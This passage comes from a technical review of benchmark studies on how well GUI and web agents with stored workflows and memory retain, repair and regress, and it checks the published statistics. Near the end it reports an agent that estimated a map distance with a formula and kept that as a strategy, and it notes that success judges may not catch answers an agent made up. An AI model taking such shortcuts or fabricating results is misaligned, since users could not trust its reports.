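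The results don't support Li's further claim that the gains are similar across benchmarks because the compiler produces faulty programs at a similar rate everywhere. The task sets differ in size, so a gain of 2.6 tasks is 17% of the AndroidWorld set and 43% of the OSWorld set.

On WebArena, PreAct needed a good fallback as well as a check that rejected bad programs. The tasks asked for information from a shop's administration pages, and the check rejected about 83% of the programs. When a program was rejected, PreAct had nothing to run the second time, and in this version of the experiment it gave up instead of calling the full agent. When Li made it call the full agent, it solved 6.25 tasks on the second run, down from 7.25 on the first. Muscle-Mem, a simpler system that replays recorded actions and calls the agent when a replay fails, also solved 6.25 on the second run. On these tasks,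 the extra check therefore gave no advantage over a recording with a good fallback. PreAct's replays were reportedly 8.5 to 13 times as fast as the full agent, but this figure also comes from WebArena, where few programs gave the right answer.

The checks during a run made less difference than the check before storing. Li removed them on AndroidWorld, so the program acted without looking at the screen. Over three matched repetitions, the version with checks solved an average of 0.67 more tasks out of 15, which is too little to rule out chance. These tasks are short, and the screen rarely changes unexpectedly. The checks should matter more when it does, but this experiment didn't test that.

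A stored program can also interfere with other tasks. Li built a store from the six OSWorld tasks and tested it on 30 others. The agent solved 21, 15 and 14 of them in three attempts, compared with about 20 in a single attempt with an empty store. On around six tasks per attempt, it chose an unsuitable program, such as one for clearing Chrome's history when the task was about email, and this used up time before the full agent could take over. One attempt with an empty store is not enough to measure the loss precisely.

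A program has to pass only one check to enter the store. The Chrome program worked in three of its five repetitions, so at that rate it would have about a 60% chance of entering and would then fail two times in five. Requiring it to pass three checks in a row would cut its chance of entry to about 22%, but a single check took a median of 76 seconds on AndroidWorld and 141 seconds on OSWorld, longer than the agent's original run in both cases.

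The check also requires a way to verify that the outcome is correct and a way to reset the task. A benchmark provides both, but an ordinary workplace usually doesn't. The reset is needed because running the program again repeats its effects, which could add the same contact twice or send the same payment again. As Li suggests, a deployed agent could instead try the program in a separate test copy or inspect the result without repeating the actions. For the merge request, it could open the finished request and read the reviewer's name. This would confirm that the original run had worked, but only another run could show that the stored program works.

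## How much can a limited number of repairs recover?

An agent that enters Roshan Jossy as the assignee instead of the reviewer may notice the mistake and correct it while the form is still open. This is recovery within a run, and it doesn't change anything the agent has stored. If the agent doesn't notice, the run fails, and the agent or its maintainer can then change the stored workflow or the agent's own program before the next run. This is repair between runs. An agent can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, it might correct the same mistake every Monday but never store the correction for later runs.

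### Correcting a mistake during the run

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, measured recovery within runs on Android devices. Their benchmark, GraceBench, has 169 tasks in ten apps, including map, music and shopping apps. For each app, they mapped the screens and the actions that lead from one to another, and for each task they marked the part of the map that leads to the goal. Eleven models attempted every task twice, once with a short statement of the goal and once with step-by-step instructions, making 3,718 runs of up to 15 actions each. Every run was recorded on video. AI evaluators labelled each step as staying on the path, making no progress, leaving the path or returning to it, and human experts checked a sample of the labels.

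Agents left the path or repeated actions in a loop at least once in about 51% of the 1,294 successful runs.

Zhang and colleagues report how often a model returned to the path after leaving it, and a "recovery ability" score that is higher for faster returns. A return after one step scores 1, after two steps 1/2 and after three steps 1/3. A departure with no return scores 0, and the model's score is the average over all its departures. The table shows results for four of the models when given step-by-step instructions.

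| Model | Tasks solved | Steps that left the path | Departures followed by a return | Recovery ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 12.2% | 56.5% | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.8% | 7.4% | 68.6% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.7% | 19.3% | 81.1% | 0.70 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 16.6% | 33.1% | 82.1% | 0.66 |

Of the eleven models, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most tasks with either kind of instruction, but it had the lowest return rate and recovery ability. With the short instructions, its recovery ability was almost the same as that of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which solved only 12% of the tasks.

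This doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol is bad at correcting mistakes, because each model is scored only on the mistakes it makes itself. A model that rarely goes wrong on easy screens may make most of its mistakes where they are hard to correct. Zhang and colleagues accept that their score can't rank models on general recovery skill. A tester could compare that skill by starting every model from the same wrong screen, for instance with Jossy already in the assignee field.

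The maps may also miss some valid routes. With the short instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 63.9% of tasks but completed an average of only 62.6% of the transitions the maps mark as required. If every successful run had completed all its required transitions, the average would be at least 63.9%, so some successful runs must have skipped some. An agent that reaches the goal by a route outside the marked part of the map could therefore count as having left the path and never returned.

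Getting back on the path also doesn't guarantee success. Zhang and colleagues found 1,301 runs in which the agent returned after every departure they examined, but only 31% of those runs completed the task. Returning quickly seems to help. Among runs matched by task, type of instruction, progress and the time of the first departure, 25.9% succeeded when the agent returned within three actions, compared with 12.8% when it didn't. The matching can't rule out that some of this gap exists because smaller mistakes are easier to undo.

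### Recovery at budget B

For repair between runs, El Hattami and colleagues limit how many times a system may try to fix a failed artefact:

recovery at budget *B* = failed artefacts that succeed again within *B* repair attempts / all failed artefacts

The measure can only rise or stay level as *B* grows. Their repair test continues from the frozen retention test:

1. An artefact enters the repair test only if it failed on being rerun.
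2. The system that made the artefact gets up to three attempts to repair it, using its own way of updating what it stores.
3. The testers record whether the task succeeds again. After each accepted update, they also check a set of tasks that used to pass.

In SKILL.nb, maintenance agents use the record of the failed run to propose an edit to the workflow. They remove detours and backtracking, then check the edited version against logged runs or, where it is safe, by running it again. The edited version replaces the old one only if it passes both the gates and this wider validation. ReasoningBank instead adds new lessons to its bank.

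The original version of Agent Workflow Memory discards failed runs, so it is less clear how it repairs anything. If El Hattami and colleagues kept that rule, many of its "repairs" may have been new attempts with the same memory.

The published results are for a budget of two attempts.

| System | Recovery at budget 2 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 72.9% | 63.3% to 80.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 63.0% | 53.1% to 72.2% |
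| Agent Workflow Memory | 58.0% | 48.8% to 67.0% |

All three systems appear to recover most of their failures, with SKILL.nb ahead. But the intervals overlap, and the comparison has two larger problems.

### What would plain retries recover?

A flaky task can succeed on the next attempt without any repair. The repair test contains many such tasks, because every artefact in it comes from a task that the system once solved and later failed.

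The earlier example of 40 easier and 60 harder tasks shows how large this effect can be. Of the 54 tasks the agent solved in the first round, about 27 would fail at least once in the next three runs. If a maintainer reran those 27 up to twice each without changing anything, about 68% would succeed at least once. This "recovery" is higher than the published figures for ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory.

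That agent is less consistent than the systems in the study, but a more consistent one gives a similar result. An agent that solves each of 45 tasks with probability 0.95 and each of 20 others with probability 0.35 would have a retention of about 74% over three further runs, between the rates of the two older systems. Two plain retries would recover about 78% of its failures.

These calculations assume that one success counts as recovery, as the definition reads. Retention requires three successes in a row, so a flaky artefact can enter the repair test after a single failure and then count as recovered after a single success. If each attempt had to produce three successes in a row, the first agent's retries would recover only about 37% of its failures. The stricter rule would reduce the recovery rate of real repairs much less, because a repaired workflow should keep working.

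El Hattami and colleagues report no retry-only control. Such a control would rerun the same failed artefacts with the same resets, start pages, wording and number of attempts, but leave the store unchanged. Subtracting its recovery rate from the rate with repairs would give the benefit of the repairs themselves. Retries alone helped all three agents in the OSWorld tests described earlier, so the control's recovery rate would probably be well above zero.

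SKILL.nb retains 91.7% of its successes, so its failures may include fewer flaky tasks and more workflows with a real fault. Retries alone would then recover fewer of them, and repair would account for more of the 72.9%, but we can't tell without the control.

### How many workflows did SKILL.nb have to repair?

The published figures for SKILL.nb are also inconsistent. It solved 53.7% of 812 tasks, or 436, in its first round. If it retained 91.7% of these, 36 failed and should have entered the repair test. But no whole number of recoveries out of 36 gives the published recovery rate of 72.9%, since 26 would be 72.2% and 27 would be 75.0%.

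The published interval of 63.3% to 80.8% is also too narrow for 36 cases. If 26 of the 36 had recovered, the interval would run from 56% to 84%. Recovering 70 of 96 would give exactly the published interval. For the other two systems, the same calculation gives about 96 failures for ReasoningBank and 107 for Agent Workflow Memory, and their intervals roughly fit those numbers.

The extra cases may have come from another part of the study, such as the five-round experiment. El Hattami and colleagues may also have counted failed runs instead of failed artefacts, since 36 artefacts run three times each could produce up to 108 failures. Counting runs would make the interval too narrow. Or one of the figures may be wrong. Their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, repeats the percentages without the counts, but it should be possible to check against their released data.

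In a simple two-proportion test, SKILL.nb's lead over Agent Workflow Memory is significant at the 5% level if SKILL.nb had 96 cases, but not if it had 36. Its lead over ReasoningBank isn't significant with either number.

If 36 is correct, SKILL.nb's advantage comes much more from having few failures than from repairing them well. After two attempts, about 10 of its 436 tasks would still be failing. If it had recovered only 63.0%, like ReasoningBank, that number would be 13. ReasoningBank started with about 96 failures and would still have about 36 after repair. (These numbers leave out any damage that the repairs did to other tasks.)

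### What an attempt costs, and when to stop

Systems given the same two attempts can use different amounts of resources. One SKILL.nb attempt can involve several maintenance agents and a round of validation, while one ReasoningBank attempt may add only a few sentences to its store. On the 258 Hard tasks, SKILL.nb used about 36,000 tokens on maintenance and updates for each task it solved. El Hattami and colleagues give no matching figure for the other systems, which have no separate maintenance process to measure. A budget set in tokens or money would be fairer and would also show how many plain retries the same budget would allow.

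In SKILL.nb, a workflow becomes a candidate for retirement if its repair burden is too high. To calculate this burden, the system adds up the tokens used on accepted repairs for each step, divides the total by the tokens used by the largest single repair in its calibration logs, and caps the result at 1. The repair burden is the average of these results over all steps.

The cap prevents one troublesome step from ruling out a whole workflow. In a five-step merge-request workflow, constant repairs to the reviewer step alone could raise the burden to no more than 0.2. That step can lose its code and go back to written instructions while the other four stay as they are. But El Hattami and colleagues acknowledge that the number of tokens a repair takes is a poor guide to its importance. Correcting the reviewer field may take very few tokens, even though a mistake there makes the whole request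 fail. They also acknowledge that their benchmark runs tested creating workflows more thoroughly than demoting and retiring them.

### Finding the step that failed

A system with only two or three repair attempts needs to direct them at the right part of a workflow. *ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo et al., 2026) therefore stores each workflow as a "contract" that lets a program locate the fault. The contract lists the goal, the conditions that must hold at the start and the end, the steps, some recovery rules and a rule for when to stop. Each step specifies the element to use, the action, any values to enter and a check on the result.

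When a run fails, the verifier reports the number of the failed step, an error code and evidence from the page. The code indicates a small edit. The examples in the middle column apply four of the five codes to the merge request.

| Error | Example | Typical edit |
|---|---|---|
| Element not found | GitLab has renamed the reviewer dropdown | Replace or broaden the selector |
| Wrong state | The agent isn't logged in | Add the missing condition before the step |
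| Check failed | The click worked, but the reviewer field is still empty | Add the missing evidence of completion |
| Invalid input | The form rejects the name of the branch | Correct the value |

The fifth code is for loops and runs that exceed the step limit. A fifth kind of edit adds a recovery action, such as closing a pop-up or reloading the page.

Some of these edits may expose a problem without fixing it. A better check on the reviewer field would catch the mistake sooner, but it wouldn't put Jossy's name there. In the main published example, ContractSkill added the missing steps to the end of a workflow that stopped too early. None of the five edits clearly covers that repair.

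To choose between repairs, ContractSkill gives each version of the workflow a score:

score = success − λ × running cost − γ × size of the edit

The weights λ and γ set how much cost and edit size matter. The system typically makes one to three edits per round and keeps them only if the score rises. If two repairs work equally well and cost the same to run, it chooses the smaller one because that leaves more of the working procedure intact. Unlike SKILL.nb's gates, this selection requires knowing whether the whole task succeeded.

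Lu and colleagues tested the models GLM-4.6V and Qwen3.5-Plus on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a relative of WebArena whose tasks depend on images, and on 20 simpler tasks from MiniWoB. They report that repaired workflows did better on VisualWebArena than workflows the models wrote and used without repair. On MiniWoB, they also tried rewriting the whole workflow as free text after a failure, repairing without locating the fault, and repairing without limits on the edits. They conclude that the gain came from checking the workflow, locating the fault and making small edits rather than from rewriting alone.

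The comparison with free rewriting is a better test of repair than anything in the SKILL.nb study. Both methods allow another attempt after a failure, so a lucky retry can help either one, if they get the same number of attempts. The comparison still doesn't show how often the original workflow would have succeeded without changes.

Lu and colleagues also had one model use workflows that the other had written and repaired, and the workflows remained usable. At least part of a repaired workflow's success must therefore come from the stored text rather than from the model that wrote it. They tested such transfers only within the same benchmarks.

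### Repairing the agent instead of the workflow

Some failures recur across many tasks because of a weakness in the agent, such as clicking before a page has loaded. Repairing each workflow separately would then waste effort. In *Learning from Failure* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model diagnoses failed runs and writes patches for the agent's code, which people lightly check. With these patches, OpenCUA-72B's success rate on OSWorld rose from 42.3% to 48.9% without further training of the model.

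The original agent failed on 57.7% of tasks, so the 6.6-point gain equals recovering about 11% of its failures, after subtracting any tasks the patches broke.

If the failed runs used to patch an agent came from the same tasks that produced the final score, the patches might suit those tasks better than others. A repair to one workflow doesn't carry this risk. Testing the patched agent on tasks not used in the diagnosis would show how general the improvement is.

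### Repairs that need a person

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lets a person correct the agent while it works. Plover displays the agent's plan as a list that the user can edit. The user can also give instructions in words or mark the right place on a screenshot, which is useful when a form has two dropdowns that look the same. Plover then revises only the steps the agent hasn't yet carried out, so a correction to the reviewer field wouldn't make the agent choose the branches again. Plover can also propose a recovery step when it detects that the agent is making no progress.

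Working alone, the agent failed to complete 26 of 38 difficult tasks. When Venkatesan and colleagues reran these 26 with human guidance, 17 succeeded fully and 6 partly, with an average of about two interventions per task. The full recovery rate was 65%, but with so few tasks the 95% Wilson interval runs from 46% to 81%. Some of the 17 may have succeeded on a plain retry, without human help. Experts provided the guidance, and ordinary users might need more interventions or miss some mistakes.

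Plover's guidance recovers the current run, but the person may have to make the same correction in a later run unless someone saves the corrected plan and reuses it.

A person who only reports what is wrong may recover much less. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 software projects in which a simulated user keeps adding requirements. These agents write code rather than operate an interface, but the repair measure is almost the same. When the software fails its tests at some stage, the agent gets a failure report and up to two attempts to fix it. Only 15.4% of the failed stages became fully correct.

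This is far below SKILL.nb's 72.9% at the same budget, but the two figures cover different kinds of failure. Every SKILL.nb workflow in the repair test had already worked at least once, whereas many of the failed coding stages involved features the agent had never got to work. A coding stage also counts as recovered only if the software meets every requirement so far and everything that worked before the project began still works.

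Even so, adding failure reports to the new requirements raised the share of projects the models completed from 51.6% to 64.1%.

The stricter standard shows whether repaired software also meets the user's other requirements, which SKILL.nb's recovery rate can't show. In 20.9% of the cases where an agent successfully repaired one requirement, the software still failed another that the user had already stated. Sometimes the agent had never finished that other requirement, and sometimes a later edit had broken it.

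## How often does a repair or update break tasks that used to work?

A repair can break tasks the agent used to complete. For example, after a fix to the reviewer step for one project, the agent might send another project's merge request to the wrong person named Roshan. A post-repair regression occurs when a task that passed before an accepted repair or update fails afterward.

The number of tasks a change can break depends on how widely the system shares what it stores. In SKILL.nb, an edit to the reviewer step mainly affects requests that use the merge-request workflow. Agent Workflow Memory puts all its workflows for a website into the prompt, so a new workflow can also affect other tasks on that site, such as editing a GitLab issue. ReasoningBank retrieves lessons by similarity, so a request to invite someone to a project could bring up a lesson about choosing the top search result.

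### Regression after two repair attempts

El Hattami and colleagues measured regression in the same test as recovery. These are the rates for a budget of two attempts.

| System | Regression at budget 2 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 4.2% | 2.4% to 7.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 15.0% | 10.9% to 20.3% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 17.0% | 12.8% to 22.4% |

The intervals are consistent with about 260 checks for SKILL.nb, 220 for ReasoningBank and 235 for Agent Workflow Memory. If some of these checks repeated the same task after different updates, the intervals are too narrow. SKILL.nb would still differ significantly from the other two with half as many independent checks.

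A bigger concern is that the testers checked only tasks for which the system had a reusable cached trace, a saved record of an earlier successful run. The set of tasks therefore differed between systems and between updates, and tasks with a reusable trace may be easier or more common than the rest.

SKILL.nb can also use cached traces to decide whether to accept an edit. If it rejects edits that fail on certain traces, and regression is then measured on the same traces, the result will look better than it would on other tasks. El Hattami and colleagues don't say whether they kept the two sets separate. Measuring regression on tasks that the acceptance process never used would show whether the result holds without any overlap. They also caution that the comparison shows how each system's own update process behaves and doesn't isolate the effect of validation.

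### When a repair gains more than it loses

Suppose an update tries to fix *F* failed tasks and puts *P* passing tasks at risk. With a recovery rate *r* and a regression rate *g*, it gains *rF* tasks and loses *gP* on average. It is worth making only if:

*P* < (*r* / *g*) × *F*

For SKILL.nb, *r*/*g* is 72.9/4.2, or about 17, so an update can put up to 17 passing tasks at risk for each failed task before the expected loss exceeds the gain. The limit is 4.2 passing tasks per failed task for ReasoningBank and 3.4 for Agent Workflow Memory.

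WebArena rarely tests these limits. Its 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so a workflow for one template serves about three or four tasks, and repairing it after one fails puts only two or three others at risk. A company might use the same merge-request workflow for 50 recurring requests. If one failed, a SKILL.nb repair would have a 73% chance of fixing it but would break about two of the other 49 on average. Copying the workflow and repairing only the copy for the project that needs it would be safer, but the company would then have to maintain two versions.

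The formula gives a lost task and a recovered task equal weight. In practice a lost task may be worse, because its owner has stopped checking it. Counting each loss twice halves the limits to about 9, 2 and 2.

The regression rate is also an average, so a rate of 4.2% could mean that nearly every edit breaks a few tasks, or that one edit in 24 breaks every task it touches. The second pattern is easier to notice and undo.

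### How much of the regression is flakiness?

A flaky task can fail after an update that did not cause the failure. The retention test gives a rough idea of how often this happens, because nobody changed the stored artefacts during the test. The per-run success rates estimated from it earlier imply failure rates of about 3% for SKILL.nb, 9% for ReasoningBank and 11% for Agent Workflow Memory.

If each regression check was a single live run, chance failures at these rates would account for more than half of the regression measured for each system. SKILL.nb's interval includes 3%, so its repairs may not have broken any tasks. The intervals for the other two systems lie just above their chance rates, which suggests that some of their updates did break tasks.

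These chance rates are probably too high. The tasks in the regression check were passing just before the update, so they may have been more reliable than the average task that succeeded in the first round. The retention test also varied the wording and start page. If the testers replayed cached traces instead of having the model act again, flakiness would matter much less.

A tester could separate the two causes by running the same tasks with both the old and new versions of the store after each update, using the same resets, start pages and wording. The failure rate with the old version would be the rate due to chance, and any excess with the new version would be the update's effect. Detecting the difference between 9% and 15% for ReasoningBank would take about 400 runs with each version. Detecting the smaller difference between 3% and 4.2% for SKILL.nb would take roughly 3,000.

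Flakiness also raises measured recovery, because a task that passes on retry by chance counts as repaired. The true break-even limits could therefore be higher or lower than 17, 4.2 and 3.4.

### Checking an edit before accepting it

SKILL.nb's maintenance agents test an edit as described earlier and resolve any conflicts with workflows already in the store. If the edit passes, the system saves it as a new version and keeps the old one.

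Submitting the merge request again to test it creates a second request, so El Hattami and colleagues don't simply rerun the submission. An old log can't fully test the new reviewer step either. If the earlier runs picked Jossy from a list, the logs don't contain the results of a search for "Roshan", so someone would have to try the search on a test copy of GitLab and stop before the final click.

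Rolling back to an old version protects future requests but doesn't recall those already sent to the wrong colleague. It also requires someone to notice the regression and trace it to the edit that caused it. In a bank of written lessons, later lessons may build on a bad one, so deleting it may not undo all the harm.

A poor acceptance check can let broken code into the store. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* examines Agent Skill Induction (ASI), a system that stores skills as short Python functions. To verify a new function, ASI has the agent call it at the start of a fresh attempt and checks whether the attempt succeeds. If the function fails but the agent finishes the task with ordinary clicks, ASI still stores the function. On WebArena's shopping tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 72% of new functions failed at that first call, and the attempt still passed in about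 54% of those cases. PreAct's check is stricter here because the stored program itself has to reach the end.

### Which parts of SKILL.nb limit the damage?

El Hattami and colleagues also recorded regressions when they removed parts of SKILL.nb and ran it on the 258 Hard tasks. The last column gives the share of tasks that led to an accepted repair or another change to the store.

| Version | Regression | Tasks with an accepted repair or update |
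|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.3% | 73% |
| Written instructions only, no code | 8.8% | 61% |
| No demotion or retirement | 12.4% | 67% |
| Code only, no fallback | 14.7% | 48% |
| No gates | 18.6% | 66% |

The full system had the fewest regressions even though it accepted the most changes to its store. Removing the gates did the most harm. Without a check that the reviewer field shows the right name, a faulty edit can pass as a success and spread to other requests.

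The code-only result probably reflects the lack of a fallback. When an edit breaks a step's code, the task fails unless the agent can fall back on the written procedure. If the fallback works, the testers see no regression, even though the code is broken and the model has to do extra work. Fallback may therefore hide damage as well as limit it.

Disabling retirement and demotion raised regression to 12.4%. Demotion takes code away from a step that needs frequent repair. The effect is large given that the benchmark runs rarely used these mechanisms. The ranking of the parts is uncertain because each version was run only once and the regression rates have no intervals.

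A separate three-round experiment on the same tasks changed only how much evidence SKILL.nb needed before acting. Under a loose setting, SKILL.nb released a workflow after four similar runs, wrote code for a step after three validated examples, and removed the code after five repairs. Under a strict setting, the thresholds were eight runs, five examples and two repairs. By the third round, the loose setting's regression rate had reached 22.0% and its success rate had fallen from 32.0% to 27.1%. Under the strict setting, success stayed near 31%. SKILL.nb's usual thresholds gave 38.3% success and 3.3% regression.

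The loose version kept its gates and acceptance checks, so those checks alone can't prevent regressions. For example, four successful merge requests might all come from projects with short reviewer lists. A workflow based on them could pass every check and then fail on a project with a long list.

SKILL.nb's usual thresholds differ between kinds of task. The system blends a threshold estimated for one group with one estimated from all groups, and the group's own estimate has a weight of *n*/(*n* + 2), where *n* is its number of logged cases. This blending has almost no effect. It would keep small groups close to the common threshold, but the safety rule described earlier accepts no threshold for a group with fewer than 52 cases, and at 52 cases the group's own weight is already 96%. For groups with 1 to 51 cases, the decision goes to a maintenance review instead, so some of the benefit credited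 to the thresholds may come from those reviews.

### Five rounds with updates switched on

The repair test covers at most a few updates to each artefact. El Hattami and colleagues measured the effect of continual updating by running all 812 tasks five times and letting each system keep changing its store. Each round used a new task order, new start pages and new wording, which were the same for all three systems.

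| System | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 53.7% | 52.0% | 54.3% | 55.4% | 55.7% |
| ReasoningBank | 49.8% | 49.4% | 48.2% | 45.6% | 45.2% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 46.4% | 43.8% | 45.1% | 44.0% | 39.4% |

SKILL.nb's gain of 2.0 points could be chance. If scores vary from pass to pass as much as they did for the coding agents described earlier, the difference between two rounds of 812 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The losses of 4.6 points for ReasoningBank and 7.0 for Agent Workflow Memory are harder to attribute to chance. Agent Workflow Memory's first-round score may be a copied figure, but the method also lost 4.4 points between the second and fifth rounds.

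The break-even formula alone wouldn't predict these losses. After the retention test, ReasoningBank had about 3.2 passing tasks for every failed one and Agent Workflow Memory about 2.5, both below their break-even limits, so one round of repairs at the published rates should have left each with more working tasks. But in the five-round test, the systems could update after every task, including those they had just solved, which gave them many more chances to store something harmful.

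Comparing each system with a version whose store was frozen after the first round would have shown how much of the decline came from updates and how much from new wording and start pages. The totals also combine gains and losses, so SKILL.nb's net gain of 16 tasks could be 20 gained and 4 lost, or 80 gained and 64 lost.

SKILL.nb's dip in the second round coincided with the demotion of workflows created late in the first round, when the system had seen only one or two examples of some tasks. Maintenance used fewer tokens per solved task with reuse, falling to 69% of the first-round level by the fifth round.

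### Learning adds variation and depends on task order

An agent that keeps learning can also vary more between runs, because a lucky or unlucky early result changes what it stores, which affects later tasks. Ye and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini on WebArena, VisualWebArena and SCUBA, a set of tasks in customer-relations software. They ran each benchmark three times with each of Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank and an agent without memory.

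The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 of 24 cases, which covered two memory systems in twelve task domains each. It rose in ten domains with ReasoningBank and in seven with Agent Workflow Memory, which also had three decreases and two ties. On GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory, 7.8 with ReasoningBank and 2.8 with Agent Workflow Memory. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the overall pattern for ReasoningBank is better evidence than the result in any single domain.

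Task order had a clearer effect. WebArena's default order tends to put easier tasks first. In two of the three task sets that Ye and colleagues plotted, success began around 75% and fell below 40% after about 150 tasks. In the default order, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than the agent without memory, a difference that could easily be chance. With the tasks shuffled, it scored 4.5 points lower than that agent. In one shuffled order, success was 49.8% with ReasoningBank, 49.1% with Agent Workflow Memory and 54.8% without memory.

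An agent can carry a bad lesson from one task into later ones. One agent estimated a distance with a formula because the map site was slow. The answer happened to be accepted, and the agent then stored the formula as a strategy. The earlier in a run this happened, the more often the agent retrieved the formula in later tasks. Other lessons were to use an API, which the browser-only agent couldn't do, or to ask the user for confirmation, which could leave it waiting until time ran out.

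Ye and colleagues told the memory system the true result of every task, so these lessons did not come from mistaking failures for successes. When they also supplied the checker's criteria, browser error messages and clearer rules about what to store, ReasoningBank's success rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in that shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other. They report that this recovered 31% of the loss, though the published averages suggest a larger share if the loss is measured from the agent without memory. Even with this help, which a deployed agent wouldn't fully have, ReasoningBank succeeded less often than the agent without memory.

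Outside a benchmark, the system also has to judge for itself whether a run succeeded. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* compares such judgements with the benchmark's results. On the shopping tasks, about half of the workflows that Agent Workflow Memory extracted came from runs the benchmark scored as failures. Of the runs ReasoningBank labelled as successes, the benchmark scored 53% as failures with Gemini 3 Flash and 60% with GPT-5.4-mini. The original WebArena checkers, which sometimes reject correct work, may inflate these figures. The judge sees the agent's text and sometimes the final screen, but not the pages in between, so it may be unable to tell whether the agent found an answer or made it up.

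The study also ran each system three times on the 187 shopping tasks. The table gives the share of tasks solved in all three runs, with the implied retention over two further runs in brackets. The agent without memory could take up to 15 steps and the others up to 10, because the others also use tokens for memory and skills.

| System | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
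| No memory | 42.2% (88%) | 27.8% (72%) | 38.5% (84%) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 35.8% (87%) | 21.4% (71%) | 33.2% (80%) |
| ASI | 37.4% (84%) | 26.7% (81%) | 36.4% (83%) |
| ReasoningBank | 38.5% (85%) | 17.6% (67%) | 34.2% (86%) |

With each of the three models, the agent without memory had the most tasks that it solved in every run. Its implied retention was highest only with Gemini, so its advantage came mainly from solving more tasks in the first place. Each run of the memory agents built its memory from scratch, so these figures measure the whole learning process rather than the reuse of a fixed memory. They are no evidence that memory makes an agent consistently more dependable.

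These results conflict with the SKILL.nb study, in which ReasoningBank solved 49.8% of tasks and CodeAct, the agent without memory, solved 38.3%. The plain agents in the other two studies may have been better designed than CodeAct. Some of CodeAct's published scores are also suspect, as explained earlier. Either way, an improvement over CodeAct is weak evidence that stored lessons help a good agent.

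### When the model or the whole agent changes

Retraining the model can affect every task at once, even if nobody edits a stored workflow. In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model's actions without spoiling its good plans. Their model writes its reasoning and then an action, so it might correctly plan to choose Jossy as reviewer but then click the assignee field. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can then make the whole response less likely, including the correct plan.

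PACT compares the model's written plan with a known correct action. If the plan is right but the action is wrong, PACT stops penalising the words of the plan and trains the model to prefer the correct action after the same reasoning. Cai and colleagues trained a baseline with ordinary reinforcement learning, two versions that repaired actions without protecting the plan, and a version with the full method. They compared the models' choices on 8,444 recorded phone screens. In one test the models received only the overall goal, and in the other they also received an instruction for the current step.

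| Version | Goal only: newly right / newly wrong | With step instruction: newly right / newly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of any wrong action | 669 / 638 | 436 / 656 |
| Repair only where the plan was right | 591 / 720 | 380 / 719 |
| The same repair with plan protection (PACT) | 631 / 553 | 476 / 502 |

Adding plan protection cut the newly wrong actions by 23% in one test and 30% in the other. PACT kept 89.5% and 92.4% of the baseline's correct actions in the two tests, respectively. With the step instruction, it still broke slightly more actions than it fixed. It corrected about a quarter of the baseline's errors and broke only 7.6% of the actions the baseline got right, but the baseline had been right on 6,580 screens, 3.5 times as many as it got wrong.

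Cai and colleagues trained all four versions separately from the same starting model, so the "newly wrong" actions are differences between models, not skills that one model lost. Training the baseline a second time would show how many such differences arise by chance. On complete tasks, PACT solved 80 of 116 in AndroidWorld, compared with 70 for the baseline, and 163 of 369 in OSWorld, compared with 151. These net gains don't show how many tasks the baseline solved and PACT did not.

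Developers can track which tasks an update breaks. *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent* (Marreed, Oved and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM Research developed CUGA, an agent that reached 61.7% on WebArena. A comparison screen lists the tasks a new version fixed, the newly added tasks it failed, and the tasks it failed that the previous version had solved. The team tested each new version on the previous sample of tasks before moving to a larger one. The samples grew from 22 tasks to 44, 90, 190 and finally all 812.

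Small samples are quick to test but can miss regressions. If a change breaks 5% of working tasks, a sample of 22 has about a one in three chance of including none of the broken ones, even if the old version solved all 22. A sample of 190 would almost certainly include at least one. Marreed and colleagues also ran tests in parallel, which cut evaluation time from days to hours and makes repeated testing more practical.

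The same code can take different routes on the same task, so a list of newly failing tasks will include some that pass on some runs and fail on others. A developer could rerun each listed task several times on both versions before looking for a cause. If the old version also fails sometimes, the change may not be the cause. If only the new version fails, the developer has a specific regression to fix before release.

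## Does a changed interface make tasks harder for an agent that starts fresh?

If a saved workflow fails after a software upgrade, the new interface may be harder for any agent, or the workflow may just be out of date. To tell which, a tester can run the same tasks on both versions with a fresh start, where the agent has no stored artefacts. Any difference in results beyond chance then comes from how well the agent handles each interface.

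### What changes between releases

For *TransBench*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected screenshots of old and new Android versions of about 80 Chinese apps. In 20 pairs of matching screens, they recorded what had happened to each element. About 43% of the old elements stayed the same, 34% moved (often with a new label or icon too), 3% changed only their label or icon, and 20% disappeared. The new versions also added many elements.

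The page's code changes as well. El Hattami and colleagues show this with GitLab's commit history, the list of past changes to a project. GitLab 15.7 has no history button, so the agent has to click a link that reads "48 Commits". Version 16.11 has a button labelled "History". Version 18.9 moves the button and adds a test identifier, a name in the page's code that automated tests use to find an element. Users don't see the identifier, but browser code can keep using it after the layout changes.

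Some of these changes could make the task easier. An agent looking for the project's history is more likely to recognise a button called "History" than a count of commits.

### Finding one element on one screen

Lu, Yu and colleagues gave six models an instruction and a screenshot and asked each where to click. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL, found the right element 88.9% of the time on old Android versions and 90.3% on new ones. For the other five, the scores differed by less than a percentage point. The new versions therefore did little to make elements harder for these models to find.

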